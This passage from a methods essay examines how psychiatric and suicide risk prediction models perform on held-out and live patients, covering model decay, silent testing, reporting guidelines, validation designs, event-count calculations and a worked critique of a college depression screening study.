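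Walker and colleagues tested one model on two sets of patients, so their comparison includes any change in case mix. Simon, Cruz and colleagues (2023) made a comparison closer to Xiong's in *Stability of Suicide Risk Prediction Models During Changes in Health Care Delivery*. They used about 13.1 million specialist visits to four health systems from late 2015 to 2019, when the systems were introducing suicide prevention programmes. A self-harm model built on visits from 2009 to mid-2015 had an AUC between 0.840 and 0.849, and new models built for each year had AUCs between 0.790 and 0.853. Even when the best new result is compared with the worst old one, the ageing formula gives a loss of under 4%.

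It isn't clear why the performance of the models at Mass General Brigham declined faster. The number of patients is one likely reason, since a model trained on millions of visits has more stable weights. The seven systems Walker and colleagues studied are also insurers, so their records include claims as well as clinical notes and codes. Their models use five years of each patient's history, while Xiong and colleagues used one year.

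### A silent test at Vanderbilt

These tests all used stored records, but Walsh and colleagues ran their model inside Vanderbilt's live record system from June 2019 to April 2020. Whenever an adult registered for a hospital stay, an emergency visit or day surgery, the system calculated the patient's risk. It stored the result without showing it to anyone, because nobody had yet tested the model outside research systems. The model made 115,905 predictions. Within 30 days of a visit, 85 patients had a recorded suicide attempt and 395 had recorded suicidal ideation.

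The AUC for attempts was 0.797, down from 0.90 in development. With 85 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.85, so chance doesn't explain the drop. The AUC for ideation was 0.836, although the researchers had trained the model only on attempts. This ideation figure is the Vanderbilt benchmark for the Navy test.

Age may not explain much of the difference either. The development sample compared 3,250 people who had attempted suicide with 12,695 adults who had no history of an attempt. The comparison group therefore left out people who had attempted suicide years ago and were not about to do so again, who are among the hardest to classify. In live care, the model had to rank every patient. It did best among adult inpatients (0.842), worse in the emergency department (0.700) and barely better than chance in the psychiatric service (0.544), where most patients have similar risk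 factors and treatment may prevent some attempts.

The number needed to screen is the number of flagged visits for every flagged visit followed by the outcome, or 1 divided by the positive predictive value. In the highest-risk group it was 271 for attempts and 23 for ideation. Across all visits, roughly one in 900 preceded an attempt, so the top group had about three times the average rate. Walsh and colleagues consider 271 feasible and compare it with cholesterol screening, which needed 418 to prevent one cardiac death when it was introduced. Whether screening is worthwhile depends on what a clinic does for the 270 flagged visits that are not followed by an attempt.

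### When clinicians act on the predictions

A silent test measures a model's accuracy without affecting patients' outcomes, because clinicians don't see the predictions. Once clinicians see them, a useful model can appear to fail because clinicians prevent some of the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, and without any alerts 100 of the flagged patients and 90 of the others would attempt suicide. The AUC of this yes-or-no flag is 0.72. If clinicians respond to the flags and prevent 50 of the 100 attempts, the AUC falls to 0.63 and the positive predictive value falls from 10% to 5%.

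If the response did harm, and attempts among flagged patients rose to 150, the AUC would rise to 0.77. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove this pattern in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* for a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and clinicians previously treated nobody or everybody. If clinicians used to treat nobody and now treat the high-risk group, a falling AUC means benefit and a rising one means harm. The researchers also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed nothing, because any effect on patients would have made the old predictions wrong.

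Programmes that act on a model's predictions may well change patients' outcomes. The Veterans Health Administration used a suicide model to direct extra care to the 0.1% of patients at highest risk. A study cited in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* found that the programme was associated with more safety plans and fewer documented suicide attempts. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the more effective a model and the care it prompts are, the faster the model will seem to degrade.

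Refitting on these outcomes can be dangerous. In the example, a refitted model would assign the flagged patients a 5% risk. If clinicians then stopped the extra care, their risk would go back to 10%.

One workaround is to test the model only on patients who didn't get extra care. But those are mostly people with low predicted risk, and the group changes as clinicians come to trust the model more. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that this approach can raise false alarms, and examines how too much trust in a model can delay discovering that it has got worse. Statistical methods can instead estimate what would have happened without the predictions, but they depend on knowing why clinicians treated some patients and not others.

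### Ways to update a model, and their costs

The simplest repair is recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without refitting the model and needs far fewer events than building one. Walsh and colleagues fitted a two-number correction to the first five months of their live test, and it removed the detectable miscalibration in the next five. But recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it can't restore a lost AUC. Ripperger and colleagues found the same when they recalibrated their retrained Navy model.

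Refitting on recent patients can change the order, but it discards data from earlier patients. Single-year models had the second-lowest AUCs at Mass General Brigham, and some of the yearly models in the four health systems did worse than the old model they might have replaced. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) add that retraining can overfit and may do no better than recalibration (*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*). The gains can also be small. When researchers retrained the veterans' suicide model for patients involved with the legal system, its positive predictive value rose by 0.7 percentage points, or about five more correctly identified patients a month (*Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*).

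Pooling all years gives the model more events to learn from, but earlier patients can outnumber recent ones, and someone has to keep the old records and match their codes to the new ones. ADAPT requires only the old models' weights, so a hospital could use it without access to past patients' records. However, it relies on an assumption about the future, and so far the evidence for it in real patients comes from a single outcome in two health systems.

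Monitoring can show when a model needs repair, provided that someone also tracks which patients are being scored. Davis and colleagues followed the Vanderbilt model in live use, counting either ideation or an attempt as the outcome. The monthly number needed to screen had a median of 19 in the first year and jumped to 136 in February 2021. It jumped because Vanderbilt had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients, not because the model had deteriorated. Among the original group, the number was still 22.

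When the outcome is rare, a decline in a model's performance takes longer to detect. At the rate in Vanderbilt's silent test, only eight or nine people a month have a recorded suicide attempt, so chance alone could move a monthly AUC by 0.18 in either direction. A smaller hospital might need years to detect a real decline. If it bought the model from a company, the licence may forbid local recalibration or retraining, and the hospital would then have to wait for the company's update or switch the model off.

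## How held-out tests are designed and reported

Few mental-health prediction models have been tested in a way that could show how much their scores differ between development data and held-out patients, let alone why. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 review, covers 167 models and 29 external validations, but only 14 of the models were externally validated. Researchers properly assessed both discrimination and calibration in 5% of the development studies and 28% of the external validations. In most of the others, they ignored calibration or measured it wrongly.

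Meehan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, found much the same across 308 models for psychiatric disorders in general. Three-quarters of the models had some internal validation, but the team judged only 15% of those validations adequate. Researchers often cross-validated only part of the model-building process. Of 110 cross-validated models, only 25 came from researchers who had repeated all predictor selection and tuning inside each round, or had chosen the predictors beforehand. The other 85 models' scores probably include some bias from selecting the predictors or settings that scored best.

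The external tests in that review were often too small as well. Eleven models had an AUC at least as high in new patients as in development, but some of these results may have been due to chance, because only four of the models were tested on more than 100 people with the outcome.

Research on detecting depression from language relies on a narrower set of data. More than half of the performance estimates in the 2026 review that Ishikawa and Duke cite came from the DAIC family of interview datasets, so those estimates measure only how well models perform on a few hundred related interviews.

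Both reviews of psychiatric models are somewhat dated. Meehan and colleagues stopped searching in September 2020, and the suicide review's search for new models ended in November 2021. Neither review can show whether practice has improved since the current guidelines came out.

### What the guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guideline by Collins and colleagues, has a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report. Several items deal with held-out tests.

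| Subject | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Data partitions | How they used the data for development and testing, and whether they split them |
| Participants | Sources, dates, centres and entry criteria, and how the test patients differ from the development patients |
| Sample size | How they arrived at the size of each data set and why it is enough, with the number of people and events in each analysis, including tuning |
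| Performance | Every measure and plot they used, with confidence intervals and results for key subgroups |
| Thresholds | How they chose any cut-off that turns a risk into a yes or no |

According to the glossary, nobody in the test data should also be in the data used to train, tune or choose a model. Under the checklist, researchers should report "all model building steps", including tuning, but no item covers how many versions of the model they tried. Readers need that number to judge how much the chosen model's development score is inflated.

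TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a study that tested its model on eight people could satisfy every item by stating that number clearly. Reporting is still often unclear, though. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review of 201 papers, found that 75 of the 153 papers using English data never stated that the data were in English.

Readers can judge the quality of a test with *PROBAST+AI*, a tool by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025). It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, the analysis questions cover sample size, validation method, missing data, leakage and overfitting.

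Keeping the two sets of questions separate is useful because a badly built model can still be tested fairly. For example, if a model was developed on far too few patients, an AUC of 0.60 in a large external sample may still be a trustworthy estimate of its performance.

The overall rating is much less informative than the answers to the individual questions. According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, one poor domain is enough to give the whole development or evaluation part a poor rating. Reviewers who used the earlier version of the tool rated all 167 suicide models and 27 of the 29 external validations at high risk of bias. When nearly everything gets the same rating, it can't help anyone choose between models, and it doesn't show whether a reported AUC is too high by 0.01 or by 0.20.

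### The dispute over random splits

Both reviews of psychiatric models treat a single random split as a fault. It was the most common kind of internal validation in the suicide review, used for 50 of the 167 models. Some of the poor ratings in these reviews therefore reflect one side of a long-running argument between statisticians and people who work in machine learning.

The statisticians' case is strongest in small samples. In their guide to evaluating models, Collins and colleagues drew samples of various sizes from the trauma trial described earlier, fitted a model to 70% of each sample and tested it on the other 30%. With 200 patients, that left 140 for fitting and 60 for testing. The test AUCs varied widely, and on average they were well below the AUC of a model built on the full trial. About 15% of the trial's patients died, so a test set of 60 would contain around nine deaths, and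 the standard error of its AUC would be about 0.09. Bootstrap estimates from the same small samples were much closer to the true value.

Collins and colleagues also worry that a researcher who gets a poor result from one random split can keep drawing new splits, without reporting the earlier ones, until the model looks good.

The argument for held-out tests in machine learning is that resampling can't repeat every step of model development. Cross-validation and the bootstrap estimate the performance of a whole procedure, so they work only if a computer can rerun all of it. Much of the work on a neural network consists of human decisions, such as dropping a noisy input after looking at the errors or changing the architecture after reading a paper. Nobody can repeat those decisions for each resample, so measuring how much they inflated the score requires patients who played no part in them.

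Splitting also does little harm when there are plenty of patients. Coley and colleagues' random forest did no worse on later visits when they built it on only half the people, and the bootstrap badly overestimated the forest's AUC. These findings count against the claim that a split adds nothing in very large samples, at least for flexible models.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Besides making an exception for highly complex models, Collins and colleagues accept a split when privacy rules stop researchers from combining two databases. In both cases, they want both parts to be very large. The reasonable policy depends on the number of events and on whether the procedure can be automated:

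- With few events and a fully scripted procedure, researchers should build the model on everyone and use nested cross-validation. For a regression with a handful of predictors, the bootstrap works too.
- With thousands of events and a flexible model, they should hold out a test set, because they can afford to.
- With few events and many choices made by hand, neither method gives a good answer. The development score is too high, a small test set is too noisy, and the researchers need new patients.

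Splitting by date or hospital avoids some of the objections to a random split, since the test patients differ from the development patients in a way that matters. But *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* classes a test on later patients as a weak form of validation. Collins and colleagues advise against splitting by date during development, because the model is then trained on older patients, whose care may be out of date, and the most relevant patients are left out.

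Testing a model on the most recent years means leaving them out of training, but they needn't stay out. Researchers can train on the early years, test on the late ones, report the result and then refit the same procedure on all the years for actual use. The final model isn't quite the one they tested, though it should usually be a little better. Collins and colleagues mention another option, which is to estimate the predictors' weights from all the years and the average risk from only the most recent ones.

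### Leaving out one site at a time

When the data come from several hospitals or studies, researchers can test a model on new places without giving up any of the data. The method is called internal-external cross-validation. It works like ordinary cross-validation, except that each group is a whole site:

1. Set one site aside.
2. Repeat every model-building step on the remaining sites.
3. Score that model on the site set aside, with a confidence interval.
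4. Do the same for each of the other sites.
5. Combine the results in a meta-analysis that estimates both the average score and how much it varies between sites.
6. Build the final model on all the sites.

Collins and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which hospital patients with Covid-19 will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 74,944 patients from nine UK regions. When they left out each region in turn, the AUC was always between 0.75 and 0.77. A hospital in any of those regions could reasonably expect an AUC of about 0.76.

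Chekroud and colleagues used the same design, training on four antipsychotic trials and testing on the fifth. A random split of the pooled patients would have put people from every trial in both the training and test sets, so it could not have shown that the models failed in a trial they hadn't seen.

The variation in AUC between sites matters more to a new clinic than the average. Suppose the average AUC over many sites is 0.75, and the true AUCs vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. With enough patients, the confidence interval for the average could be as narrow as 0.74 to 0.76, yet one in twenty new sites would have an AUC below about 0.67. With only four or five sites, researchers can barely estimate that standard deviation.

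The sites in one study also tend to share a protocol and a way of recording outcomes, so the method can't show how a model performs when those change. Collins and colleagues suggest that a site with poor results could be dropped and the model rebuilt without it. This makes sense if the site's records are faulty. But if its patients are merely hard to predict, dropping it raises the reported average without showing how well the model would work at another clinic with similar patients.

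### From the intended use to the final score

Most errors in held-out tests come from decisions researchers make after seeing a result, so a sound test depends on doing the steps in the right order.

1. *Define the intended use.* The researchers state which patients the model is for, when a clinician will run it and what decision it will inform. In 41% of the suicide models and validations, the moment of use was unclear. One of the models counted back from each patient's first suicide attempt or, for everyone else, from their last recorded visit, which no clinic could do.
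2. *Split by person, then by site or time.* All of a person's records go on one side. After that, the split should copy the change the model will face. If other hospitals will use it, the researchers hold out whole hospitals. If the same hospital will use it next year, they hold out the latest period.
3. *Fix the model and its threshold.* This includes the rules for missing data and any cut-offs that turn a measurement into a category. A public protocol, registered before anyone opens the test data, lets outsiders check that nothing changed.
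4. *Plan the number of events.* A test set needs enough people with the outcome to give a useful interval.
5. *Score once.* If a programming error forces a second run, the researchers report both. If they change the model because the score was disappointing, the test patients have become development data, and the next test needs new ones.
6. *Report development and test results side by side*, with the same measures and the same threshold.

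The fourth step takes a short calculation. With the standard error given earlier for a rare outcome and a true AUC of 0.75, a 95% interval of $\pm w$ requires $n_1$ people with the outcome, where

$$n_1 \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.28}{w}\right)^2.$$

An interval of 0.05 on either side of the estimate requires about 120 people with the outcome, and one of 0.03 requires about 330. If 1% of patients attempt suicide, the wider interval requires a test set of 12,000 patients. *Tutorial*, a guide to prediction research on blood clots, advises against testing a model on fewer than 100 events. By this formula, 100 events give an interval of just over 0.05 on either side, which is precise enough to distinguish a good model from a useless one but not to distinguish between two good models.

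The cases counted in a held-out test have to be people, or at least independent events. In the suicide review, 49 models and validations used data that could include several records per person, and 24 of them gave their sample size only in visits, so readers can't work out how precise the AUC is.

### What belongs beside the score

Readers can use the development and test AUCs, each reported with a confidence interval, to judge whether there is a gap and whether chance could explain it. They need other results to find out what caused the gap.

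A report of a held-out test should describe case mix first, because a drop in score means something different if the test patients are more alike than the development patients. One line is enough to give the average and spread of the predicted risks in each sample. Calibration should be reported with a plot, the intercept and the slope. Meehan and colleagues found that only 68 of 308 models had any test of calibration, and that 15 of those had only the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. A clinic can't tell from that test's p-value whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

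Subgroup results can reveal errors that cancel out overall. Collins and colleagues cite a test of the Framingham heart-disease score in which the score overestimated risk in men at every age. But each subgroup needs enough people with the outcome. If a test set has 120 people with the outcome and a tenth of them belong to a minority group, that group's AUC is based on only 12 people with the outcome and has a standard error of about 0.08. The AUC is still worth reporting with its confidence interval, so that others can pool it.

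Researchers should include abandoned models when they report how many they tried, because the best model's score alone doesn't show how much of it may be luck. Meehan and colleagues counted 64 models, about a fifth of the total, that researchers had chosen by comparing several methods on their data.

Some studies report one figure for all their patients, which hides the gap between performance on development data and on held-out patients. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of the 800 patients used to build it and 70% of 200 held-out patients. Its accuracy over all 1,000 is 90%, which matches neither group, and the researchers could raise it by holding out fewer people. With 900 patients for development and 100 held out, the same two accuracies would combine to 92.5%.

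Averaging results over test sets also hides differences between them. An average AUC of 0.75 could come from three hospitals that each score 0.75, or from two that score 0.85 and a third that scores 0.55, where the model should not be used.

### Protecting a test set that many teams share

A team that follows all these rules can still contribute to overfitting if hundreds of other teams use the same test patients. Competition organisers try to prevent this by keeping the labels on their own server and limiting how many times each team can upload predictions for scoring. The depression competitions built on the DAIC interviews allowed each team five attempts.

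Each score reveals a little about the hidden labels, so the limit restricts how much a team can find out about them. With unlimited attempts, a team could change one prediction at a time, see whether the score rises, and eventually work out every label without learning anything about depression, but five attempts are far too few for this.

Even when each team is limited to five attempts, luck can inflate its best score. On a test set of 47 people, like the one in DAIC-WOZ, the best of five equally good models would score about 0.04 too high on average, assuming a true AUC of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.8 between the models' errors. If 50 teams each made five attempts, the best of the 250 would be about 0.11 too high. The cap therefore limits inflation in each team's own result much better than in the top result across all teams.

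Organisers can keep back a second group of patients and score only each team's final entry on them. They can also ask teams to submit their models instead of predictions, so that teams never see the test interviews. Otherwise, someone could listen to the recordings and guess who sounds depressed.

These protections end when the test labels become available. Ishikawa and Duke could score 96 models on the E-DAIC test participants because they had the labels, and any other team with the labels can try as many models as it likes. The existing interviews have been in use for a decade, and organisers could help the field most by offering a new set whose labels nobody outside has seen.

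### A test on college students

*Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification* (October 2026) follows much of this procedure. Mao, He and colleagues built random forests from a survey at one Chinese university, using predictors that included smartphone dependency, body-image concern, social support, sleep and breakfast habits. The depression model identifies students who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale, and the anxiety model does the same for the seven-question GAD-7.

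The development data for depression covered 1,096 students, 102 of them above the cut-off. The fixed model was then tested on 1,468 students in Shanghai, 148 of them above the cut-off. For anxiety, 66 students in the development data and 79 in the Shanghai data were above the cut-off. Nothing was changed for the Shanghai test, including the threshold, which had been set on the development data to balance sensitivity and specificity.

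| Measure | Depression, development | Depression, Shanghai | Anxiety, development | Anxiety, Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.773 | 0.813 | 0.796 | 0.809 |
| Sensitivity at 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.318 | 0.167 | 0.241 |
| Specificity at 0.5 | 0.963 | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.970 |
| Sensitivity at the fixed threshold | 0.716 | 0.791 | 0.636 | 0.608 |
| Specificity at the fixed threshold | 0.710 | 0.689 | 0.845 | 0.828 |
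| Calibration intercept | −0.891 | −0.668 | −0.961 | −1.227 |
| Calibration slope | 1.119 | 1.401 | 1.129 | 1.102 |
| Brier score | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Brier score of predicting the average | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.057 | 0.051 |

The development figures are cross-validated. Mao and colleagues recalculated them after finding that they had set some predictor cut-offs using data from all the students, before dividing the students into groups. They discarded the earlier results and reported that they had done so.

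The depression model's AUC rose from 0.773 to 0.813 in Shanghai, where the 95% interval was 0.776 to 0.848. The rise is only a little over one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be chance. Or the Shanghai students may have been easier to rank. Mao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, and the AUC for depression was 0.760. If "in reverse" means that they tested a Shanghai model at the first university, students there were harder to rank with either model.

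An AUC of 0.813 means that the model ranks students fairly well, but the number of students a counselling service would have to see depends on the threshold.

At the default threshold of 0.5, the model flags 47 of the 148 Shanghai students with a high PHQ-9 score and misses 101. It also flags about 51 other students. At the fixed threshold of 0.226, it flags 117 of the 148 and misses 31, but it also flags about 410 others. The service would then have to see 4.5 students for each one with a high score, compared with about two at the default threshold. The AUC is the same at both thresholds, but a small service might sensibly prefer the default even though it misses more students.

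The sensitivity of 0.791 is a fair result because Mao and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance. If they had picked the threshold that worked best on the Shanghai students, the figure would have partly reflected fitting the threshold to those same students.

A counsellor can tell a student "Your risk is 40%" only if the model is well calibrated. Readers can reconstruct three groups of Shanghai students from the published sensitivities and specificities, to within about one student per group.

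| Predicted risk of a high PHQ-9 score | Students | Actually high | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 22.6% | 941 | 31 | 3% |
| 22.6% to 50% | 429 | 70 | 16% |
| 50% or more | 98 | 47 | 48% |

In the middle group, the real rate of 16% is lower than the lowest risk the model gave to anyone in it. The counsellor's 40% would be far too high. A slope of 1.401 means that the real log-odds rise faster than the predicted ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting usually does. The intercept of −0.668 then lowers nearly all the risks. If Mao and colleagues estimated the two numbers together, a corrected risk $q$ comes from the predicted risk $p$ by

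$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = -0.668 + 1.401\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The correction lowers a predicted 10% to 2%, 30% to 14%, and 50% to 34%. A service in Shanghai could use it, but would then need to test it on other students.

The Brier scores are consistent with this. Assigning every Shanghai student the average depression risk, 10.1%, would have given a Brier score of 0.091, almost exactly the same as the model's. For anxiety, the model scored worse than assigning everyone the average risk.

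The development column shows that predicted risks were already too high at the first university, where both models also had worse Brier scores than predicting the average risk for every student would have. Most of the poor calibration in Shanghai therefore didn't come from moving the models, though Mao and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of students may partly explain it. Giving the rarer class extra weight during training inflates predicted risks, and may have done so here. In the suicide review, researchers had used this or a similar adjustment on 41 models and had recalibrated only one of them afterwards.

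Mao and colleagues also tried a version with more predictors. It scored higher than the simpler version on both datasets, with a depression AUC of 0.812 in development and 0.845 in Shanghai, but they kept the simpler version as their main model. Anyone who now switched to the larger version because of its Shanghai score would be using the Shanghai students to choose the model. The development score alone would have justified the same choice, and 0.845 would then still be a fair test result.

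The weakest part of the study is its intended use. The students answered the questions about phones, sleep and body image in the same survey as the nine-question PHQ-9, so the model estimates their PHQ-9 answers on that day rather than predicting who will become depressed. A university that can persuade students to fill in the longer questionnaire could usually give them the PHQ-9 instead.
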